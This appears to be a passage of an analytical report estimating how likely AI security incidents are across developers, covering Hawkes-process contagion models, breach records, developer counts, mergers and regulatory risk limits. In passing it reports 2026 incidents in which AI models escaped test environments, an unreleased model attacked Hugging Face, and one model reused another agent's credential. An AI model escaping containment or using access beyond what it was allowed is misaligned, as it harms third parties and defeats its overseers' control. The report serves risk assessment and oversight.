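The longest public records of outside attacks cover breaches of personal data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) found that breaches by hackers were becoming more frequent and more severe in the United States. By contrast, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that the frequency of breaches of all kinds in eight American states was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

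Avanzi and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because the rules and habits of reporting changed while the records were being compiled. When Australia made reporting mandatory, notifications rose by 712% in a year. An analyst who treated notifications as a count of breaches would have concluded that breaches had increased eightfold. To avoid this problem, Avanzi and colleagues used records from state attorneys general, who apply more consistent rules and publish the dates when breaches occurred.

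Even these records are incomplete for recent months. Insurers call the missing breaches "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from past reporting delays. Avanzi and colleagues found that delays are lengthening, which makes these estimates too low. If 40 breaches from the last quarter have been reported so far, an analyst who expects half to have been reported by now would estimate a total of 80. If only 40% have been reported, the true total is 100.

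These records suggest that outside attacks have become more common since 2020, but they cover companies of every kind and include accidental disclosures. They don't give a growth rate for thefts of model weights.

### Repairs and pauses

Developers also responded to the incidents of 2026 in ways that should have lowered the rate of new ones. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, and Irregular paused the tests in which an OpenAI model had reached a real website, according to OpenAI.

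A pause reduces exposure only while it lasts. Take a developer that makes 10,000 test runs a month at Anthropic's rate of 1 in 47,000. Over a year, its chance of at least one incident is 92%. A two-month pause lowers this to 88% if the developer never makes up the missed runs, and leaves it at 92% if it does. If the developer instead pauses halfway through the year to make a repair that halves the rate, the chance falls to 85%, even if it makes up every missed run. (All the inputs except the rate are invented.)

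The repair is therefore the more valuable part of the pause, especially since its benefit lasts into later years. Anthropic used the time to install a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. It also moved its riskier tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed. Some of this work is AI-assisted defence, in which Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the environments that contain them. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on similar changes to its own tests and the remaining work.

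Pausing tests does little to prevent the theft of weights, because the weights remain on the developer's systems. A month without tests therefore counts as almost no exposure to escapes from test environments, but as a full month of exposure to theft. To address theft, Anthropic has since April reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

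Nobody has published incident rates from before and after these repairs. If the old rate was 1 in 47,000 runs, a developer would need about 141,000 incident-free runs just to show, by the rule of three, that the new rate was no higher.

### Self-exciting incidents

So far the rate has changed for outside reasons. In a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. A thief might find passwords that open a second company's systems, for example. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) defines the process by its rate at time t, which with the most common form of excitation is

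λ(t) = μ + Σ α exp(−β(t − Tᵢ)).

Here μ is the background rate, which counts only incidents not triggered by earlier ones. The sum covers all past incidents, and Tᵢ is the time of incident i. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. With an α of 6 a year and a β of 12 a year (both invented), an incident immediately raises the rate by 6 incidents a year, but only about a third of that increase remains after a month.

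Adding up the increase from one incident over all later times gives the branching ratio,

n = α/β,

which is the average number of further incidents that one incident causes directly. In this example it is 0.5. Those further incidents cause others in turn, so each background incident leads to a total of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

incidents, counting itself. With an n of 0.5, the total is two. The long-run average rate is therefore μ/(1 − n), or twice the background rate. If n is above 1, each incident causes more than one other on average and the number of incidents can grow without limit, as *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) explains. If α is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Poisson model.

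A model of several developers needs a separate rate for each. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* describes such a model, in which an incident at one firm can raise the rate at that firm, at others, or both. An intruder can cause the same total number of incidents by returning to the same developer or by moving on to another, but only moving on increases the number of developers hit.

### The first incident

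Self-excitation has no effect on the chance of a first incident. Until something happens, the sum in the formula is empty and the rate is just μ. If no earlier incident is still having an effect, the chance of at least one incident in Y years is

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−μY),

whatever the branching ratio. Contagion makes a second and third incident more likely, but only after the first.

Analysts rarely know μ, so they usually estimate an average rate from a record that includes incidents caused by other incidents. Suppose a group of developers has averaged 0.5 incidents a year over a long period. The Poisson model gives a 39.3% chance of at least one next year. If the branching ratio is 0.5, earlier incidents caused half of the recorded ones, so μ is 0.25. After a quiet spell, the chance of at least one incident next year is then 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22.1%.

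Immediately after an incident, the same model gives a 53% chance of another over the next year, or 1 − exp(−0.75), if the effect fades well within the year and so adds 0.5 to the accumulated rate. The Poisson model gives 39% whether or not an incident has just occurred, so it overstates the risk after a quiet spell and understates it after an incident.

An incident can also make others less likely, as when developers respond with pauses and repairs. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* includes such self-inhibiting processes. When incidents have this effect, the background rate is higher than the average rate. The next table uses invented inputs to compare three groups with the same long-run average of 0.5 incidents a year.

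| Effect of each incident | Background rate | At least one incident in the next year, after a quiet spell |
|---|---|---|
| Directly causes 0.5 others on average | 0.25 | 22% |
| None | 0.5 | 39% |
| All developers stop for a year, with no incidents | 1 | 63% |

In the last row, the average gap of two years between incidents consists of a one-year halt followed by an average wait of one year. An analyst who knows only the average can't choose between 22% and 63%, because the choice depends on what developers and attackers do after an incident.

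### Branching ratios from breach records

Cyber insurers have fitted Hawkes processes to records with thousands of incidents. In *Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, Boumezoued, Hillairet and Bessy-Roland used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's records of American data breaches from 2010 to 2016. Dividing their α by their β gives a branching ratio of about 0.4 for theft and loss and about 0.8 for hacking, though the published values for hacking are rounded so heavily that its ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. A hacking breach initially raised the rate of further breaches by less than a theft or loss did, but its effect faded about thirty times more slowly.

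The model predicted the number of hacking breaches in 2017 well. It did poorly for theft and loss because it assumed a constant background rate, while the data showed a clear trend. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020) later found that American breach data fit better if the effect of a breach peaks after a delay. That is plausible for real contagion, since intruders need time to exploit what they have taken, but delays in reporting might produce the same pattern.

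The fit to breaches from 2010 to 2016 used the dates companies reported them. Avanzi and colleagues point out that the Clearinghouse's list doesn't include the dates the breaches occurred. A new reporting rule or a batch of late reports would therefore look like contagion.

The way breaches at suppliers are counted matters too. In 2017, a breach at Sabre, a travel company, affected businesses that used its booking system. The Clearinghouse recorded it as one event, while the state attorneys general recorded a separate event for each affected company that reported. In a Hawkes process fitted to the states' records, Sabre's single breach could look like a chain of breaches that led to one another.

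Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, measured how much apparent contagion comes from outside events. They fitted the model to 2,528 attacks worldwide in 2021 and obtained a branching ratio of 0.61. When they also let the publication of software vulnerabilities raise the attack rate, the ratio fell to 0.56 using only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and to 0.36 using a much larger database.

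All versions had the same average of about seven attacks a day and differed only in how they explained the attacks. In the version with the most vulnerabilities, earlier attacks directly caused 36% of attacks, published vulnerabilities caused 29%, and 35% were background. In a simulation with a true ratio of 0.71, leaving out the outside events raised the estimate to 1.04, which would wrongly suggest that attacks were about to multiply without limit.

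Mistaking a common cause for contagion makes a first incident look less likely than it is. With an average of 0.5 incidents a year, a ratio of 0.61 gives an 18% chance of at least one in the next year after a quiet spell, while a ratio of 0.36 gives 27%. These figures assume that outside causes arrive at a steady rate and use ratios from ordinary companies, so they only illustrate the size of the error.

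Even the smaller ratio may include the effects of outside causes missing from the model. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) studied automatic warnings of network intrusions. A Hawkes process fitted a 1% sample best, but in the full data the self-excitation shrank substantially, and a Poisson model with a smoothly changing rate described the overall pattern better. The self-excitation was strongest over one or two minutes. Warnings are far more frequent than incidents, so this is weak evidence about contagion between companies over months, but it shows that how strongly events appear to trigger one another can depend on the timescale.

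Yearly counts alone can't distinguish a changing rate from incidents that lead to others. In a Hawkes process with branching ratio n, the variance of long-run counts is 1/(1 − n)² times their average, so an average of 4 and a variance of 16 would suggest a branching ratio of 0.5. But independent incidents would have almost the same average and variance if the expected number were 0.5 in quiet years and 7.5 in busy ones, with both kinds of year equally common.

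There are only a few leading AI developers, so an epidemic model may suit the industry better than a Hawkes process, which doesn't limit the number of targets. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adapts an epidemic model in which the rate of new infections depends on how many members of the group are currently infected. Such models usually also track how many members are still vulnerable, so an outbreak slows as targets run out or repair their systems.

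Boumezoued and colleagues include repairs in a second phase of their model. From a chosen date, new vulnerabilities stop affecting the attack rate, the background rate and the remaining effect of past attacks both fall, and later attacks trigger fewer others. This is a reasonable description of an industry that responds to an incident by fixing the same vulnerability everywhere. They fitted only the first phase to data, so the size of each reduction is an assumption.

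### When incidents occurred in 2026 and when they became public

Where the dates of occurrence are known, the main public cases of AI systems leaving their test environments in 2026 were much more spread out than the apparent burst in July and August suggests.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer or tester learned of it | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After 31 August |
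| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's three incidents | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July | July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's incident at Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| AISI's test of several models | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

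The table contains eleven incidents if we count AISI's test as one. Seven became public in the three weeks from 16 July to 5 August. But at least five of the eleven happened before July, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have caused those.

The disclosures did cause one another. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to alert its other customers and also led to the review that found Anthropic's fourth incident. Nine of the eleven disclosures, all except those about Hugging Face and AISI's test, seem to trace back to an earlier one. If disclosures were a Hawkes process, the branching ratio would be 9/11, or about 0.8.

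Nothing on the public record suggests that any of those nine incidents caused another. They had a common cause, the open connection at Irregular. The decision to look for such incidents did spread, however, so an analyst who fitted a Hawkes model to the disclosure dates would find strong contagion and might mistakenly warn of more attacks to come.

Incidents spread only if one helps cause another. The clearest evidence would be credentials stolen from one developer and later used to break into another. Stolen weights would also count if the thief ran the model to attack another developer, as would a malicious software package that spread from one developer's systems to another's. Break-ins at two developers through the same vulnerability would be weaker evidence. The first contributed to the second if the attacker learned of the vulnerability during it, but the two only share a cause if the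 attacker already knew.

The second Fireworks AI breach of October 2026 resembles an incident spreading between developers, but it spread from a cloud provider to its customer.

The closest thing to a link between leading developers' models occurred in AISI's test, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential from another developer's agent. The credential didn't open that developer's own systems. If we still count the two models' actions as separate incidents, one of twelve incidents followed from another, a branching ratio of about 0.08. With a single case, the 95% Poisson interval runs from almost zero to 0.46. The public record is therefore compatible with no real contagion and with nearly as much as in the example that lowered 39% to 22%.

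## How the number of developers changes the total

The examples so far have mostly used ten developers, a round number chosen for convenience. The real number depends on who counts as a developer, and changes whenever a company enters the field or merges with another. If each developer has an independent 1% yearly chance of an incident, five developers together have a 22% chance of at least one incident over five years, and thirty have a 78% chance.

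### Two developers or more than thirty

The strictest rule would count only the makers of the best models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped a capabilities index, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Two developers are too few for most purposes because a thief might settle for the third-best model.

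Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) places five developers at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a different threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training such a model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the count can include companies that don't yet have a finished model to steal. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also register with the state. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, but neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company, according to Bot Mutiny's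 *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The register may eventually provide an official count, but it could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model and has little revenue.

The European Union's threshold for models that pose "systemic risks" is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. But the number of models doesn't show how many developers there are, since thirty models could come from five developers that trained six each. Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass such thresholds has the same limitation.

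In August 2026, the European Commission first used its new powers to demand information. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* instead describes two sets of letters. One set, about safety, went to an undisclosed group that included some of the most advanced developers. The other, about copyright and overdue summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. If Mondaq is right, the figure of more than 30 counts companies that were late with paperwork and excludes any leading developer that had published its summaries.

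Developers a few months behind the leaders are the hardest to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and models with published weights as more competitive than ever, so counting developers within six months of the leaders instead of three could add several. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and METR compared the safety policies of twelve. These figures give a rough idea of the wider group's size, though neither organization set out to count developers within a few months of the leaders.

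The table applies the same illustrative 1% yearly chance to each count.

| Who counts | Developers | At least one incident in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index | 2 | 10% |
| Epoch AI's frontier of computing power | 5 | 22% |
| Companies graded by the Future of Life Institute | 9 | 36% |
| Companies whose policies METR compared | 12 | 45% |
| Companies that received the Commission's copyright letters | More than 30 | Over 78% |

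Legal counts may also miss models that companies are still testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that European duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, so they might not cover a model like the unreleased one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should learn of some models before their release. An estimate of incidents has to include unreleased models because they can be stolen or get out of a test environment.

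### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, so the model drops out of the count for theft. A developer that publishes everything it trains can have its weights stolen only between training and release. If it has unpublished weights for three months of the year, it counts as a quarter of a developer-year. A developer that publishes some models but keeps its best one private counts as a full developer-year.

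A developer that publishes its weights can still have other incidents, because it still tests models that could leave their environment, and it may hold customer data and employ people who know its secrets. If four of twelve developers publish all their weights as soon as training ends, eight developers count towards the risk of weight theft and all twelve count towards the risk of other incidents. Similarly, according to Arab48, an open licence doesn't automatically exempt a developer from the duties European law attaches to models with systemic risk, which include reporting serious incidents.

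Publishing a model's weights can even increase the number of developers to count for some incidents. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, and an organisation that holds an advanced model is a developer under the definition used here. If a thousand companies run the same published model with internet access, it could gain unauthorised access to outside computers from a thousand places. An analyst interested only in companies that train models can leave the others out, but the estimate then covers only part of the risk from the published model.

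### Twenty developers instead of ten

If ten developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of an incident, the chance of at least one over five years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With twenty developers, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Doubling the number of developers less than doubles the chance, because sometimes an added developer and one of the original ten both have incidents in the same five years.

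A newcomer changes the outcome only if all the others avoid an incident. Adding one developer to N others, each with a yearly chance p, therefore raises the aggregate probability over Y years by

(1 − p)^(N×Y) × [1 − (1 − p)^Y].

The second factor is the new developer's own chance of an incident over the whole period, which is 4.9% in this example. The first developer adds 4.9 percentage points to the total, the eleventh adds 3.0, the twenty-first adds 1.8 and the fifty-first adds 0.4.

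However, later entrants are no safer than earlier ones. Each adds 0.05 to the expected number of incidents, so for harms that add up, such as breaches of customer data, the fifty-first developer adds as much expected damage as the first. A high aggregate probability is also hard to reduce by removing developers. Going from fifty to forty lowers it from 92% to 87%, while going from ten to five lowers it from 39% to 22%.

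### Does every new organisation add risk?

These figures apply if newcomers are as likely to have an incident as existing developers. If the ten newcomers each have a 3% yearly chance of an incident, the five-year total is 87%. If they each have a 0.2% chance, perhaps because few thieves want their models, the total is 45%.

They also assume that newcomers leave everyone else's risk unchanged. Suppose thieves make ten attempts a year in total, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft within five years is then 39%, whether there are ten developers or twenty. It would be higher if the newcomers were easier targets and attracted the attempts.

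The number of incidents in which AI systems leave their test environments probably depends more on the amount of testing than on the number of developers doing it. If twenty developers split the test runs that ten used to make, and take the same care, the expected number of incidents stays the same. Testing can also grow without any new developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025. If five equal developers all quadrupled their testing, the expected number of incidents would rise as much as if fifteen more developers of the same original size had entered.

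Developers also differ in size. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had almost three times SpaceXAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If exposure were proportional to capacity, OpenAI would count almost three times as much as SpaceXAI in the total. But capacity is only a rough guide to the amount of testing, because OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve customers.

When developers share suppliers, the effective number of independent developers can be smaller than the actual number. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, and SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so even competing developers may depend on the same facility.

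### One project or several

Some proposals would reduce the number of developers by merging them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether a single project should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the West. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Governments could create such a project by merging existing projects or by closing all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson describe their analysis as a rough research note.

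A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that it wouldn't necessarily have fewer security components, because the numbers of people and buildings grow with a project's size. Suppose three companies each have 100 people with access to the weights, and a government merges them into a project with 1,000 such people. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises from 26% to 63%.

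A merged project would also have more money for security than any of its predecessors, and closer ties to the US government could give it the strongest official protection. Hadshar and Davidson think this would improve security if nothing else changed. However, the government could provide or require strong protection at several projects too, and research could make good security cheaper for all of them.

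A merger could also provoke more serious attacks and earlier ones, which would leave less time to build defences. Hadshar and Davidson expect the weights of a single large project to be harder to steal but thieves to be more motivated, and they can't tell which effect would be larger. They think a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would have an especially strong motive.

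Critics reply that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. Suppose four of five projects reduce their yearly chance of a theft to 0.1%, but the fifth stays at 2%. The chance of at least one theft in a year is still 2.4%. The objection is strong if the fifth project's model is worth stealing, but it supports a compulsory minimum standard at least as well as it supports a merger. If the standard brought the fifth project down to 0.1%, the total would fall to 0.5%. Separate projects also don't need to be as secure as a merged one, as long as each is secure enough for the models it holds.

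The number of people with access is a better guide to the risk of leaks and spying than the number of projects. Merging projects would reduce the number of people with access if it removed duplicate jobs, but a merger might instead be part of a national effort that hires thousands more.

The result also depends on whether we compare the projects on the same date or when their models are equally capable. If a merged project advanced faster, it would have a more dangerous model to protect on any given date. Comparing at equal capability removes that difference, but the merged project would have had less time to prepare its defences.

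### The break-even point

Suppose five independent projects each have a 2% yearly chance of an incident. The chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Replacing them with a single project lowers that chance only if the project's own yearly chance is below 9.6%. A project with a 9% chance would reduce the aggregate probability, even though it is more than four times as likely to have an incident as each project it replaced.

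That margin can easily disappear. Suppose each of the five projects faces one attack a year with a 2% chance of success. If merging them halves each attack's chance of success to 1% but doubles the total number of attacks from five to ten, the yearly chance of an incident is still about 9.6%. The break-even point is also lower if the original projects share some causes of incidents. If causes that affect all five account for 30% of each project's incident rate, the break-even point falls to 7.4%. If incidents always affect all five together, it falls to 2%.

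A merger of Western developers would not change the risk from developers elsewhere. Suppose there are five developers in the West and five elsewhere, each with an independent 2% chance of an incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident is then 18.3%. If the five Western developers merge into one project with a 5% chance, the total falls to 14.1%. The merger almost halves the chance of an incident in the West but reduces the worldwide chance by less than a quarter.

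The break-even point also does not account for the size of the loss. A failure at a single merged project could cost much more, because the project might hold a better model and secrets that five companies had previously kept apart. Suppose an incident costs $1 billion at any of the five original projects and $3 billion at the merged one. The five together have an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the merged project has a 5% yearly chance of an incident, its expected loss is $150 million, even though an incident is only about half as likely. Merging would reduce the expected loss only if that chance were below 3.3%.

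Competition between projects can also affect their incident rates. Hadshar and Davidson note that rivals may neglect safety to move faster, but also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems. Anthropic's July search, for example, followed OpenAI's disclosure, and a single project would have no rival to prompt such a search. Hadshar and Davidson's very tentative best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, a danger that incident rates don't measure.

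### A limit for each developer

Instead of estimating the total from each developer's risk, a regulator could choose an acceptable total and work backwards. If Q is the highest acceptable chance of at least one incident among N independent developers over Y years, each developer's yearly chance must satisfy

p ≤ 1 − (1 − Q)^(1/(N×Y)).

To keep the probability of any incident among ten developers to 1% over ten years, each developer's annual probability must be no more than 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%. This is equivalent to an average of about one incident per developer every 10,000 years.

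Dividing the target by the number of developer-years gives almost the same answer, 1% / 100 = 0.01%. This method keeps the total within the target even if incidents are connected, because the probability of at least one incident can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. It also makes it easy to divide the target unequally. The ten developers have a combined allowance of 0.1% a year, so a regulator could give half of it to one developer and split the rest among the other nine.

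If ten more developers enter, the limit for each halves to about 1 in 20,000. A developer that barely met the old limit would exceed the new one without having changed anything. To avoid this, a regulator could set limits for twenty developers from the start, but these would be stricter than necessary until the other ten enter.

The limit also depends on which event the regulator wants to prevent. If the 1% target applies to catastrophes, and one incident in ten leads to a catastrophe, the limit for each developer is about one incident in 1,000 years.

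Checking these limits against experience is practically impossible. By the rule of three, showing that an incident rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 developer-years without an incident, or 3,000 years for ten developers. A developer would instead have to estimate its rate from data on the parts of its system, such as how often each safeguard fails and how often safeguards fail together.

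### Risk limits in aviation and AI

Aviation sets numerical risk limits per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, rather than for the industry as a whole. Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

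The limit per hour stays the same however much people fly, so the permitted total grows with traffic. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year (an invented figure) and such failures occurred exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 4.9%. Doubling the traffic would raise it to 9.5%. Similarly, if each developer had a fixed limit, the permitted total would grow as more developers entered the field.

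Murray and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what models could do, not for the resulting risk. A capability threshold might require a company to strengthen its security once a model could help with serious cyberattacks. Without an estimate of how likely an incident would then be, nobody can add the companies' risks together or divide an acceptable total among them.

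Recent laws and proposals define how severe a disaster must be, but not how likely. New York defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same figures, according to National Law Review. A bill that Anthropic drafted would let the US government block a model that imminently risked harm on that scale, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

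None of these thresholds depends on how many developers there are. A regulator could consider ten models one at a time, accept a 1% chance of disaster from each, and never ask whether the resulting 9.6% chance of at least one disaster is acceptable.

New York's law could still help someone estimate such a total. According to Infobae, large developers will have to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If those summaries contained comparable probabilities, the state could add them up to get an upper limit for all registered developers without knowing how their risks were connected. Outsiders would have less information, since the law exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests.
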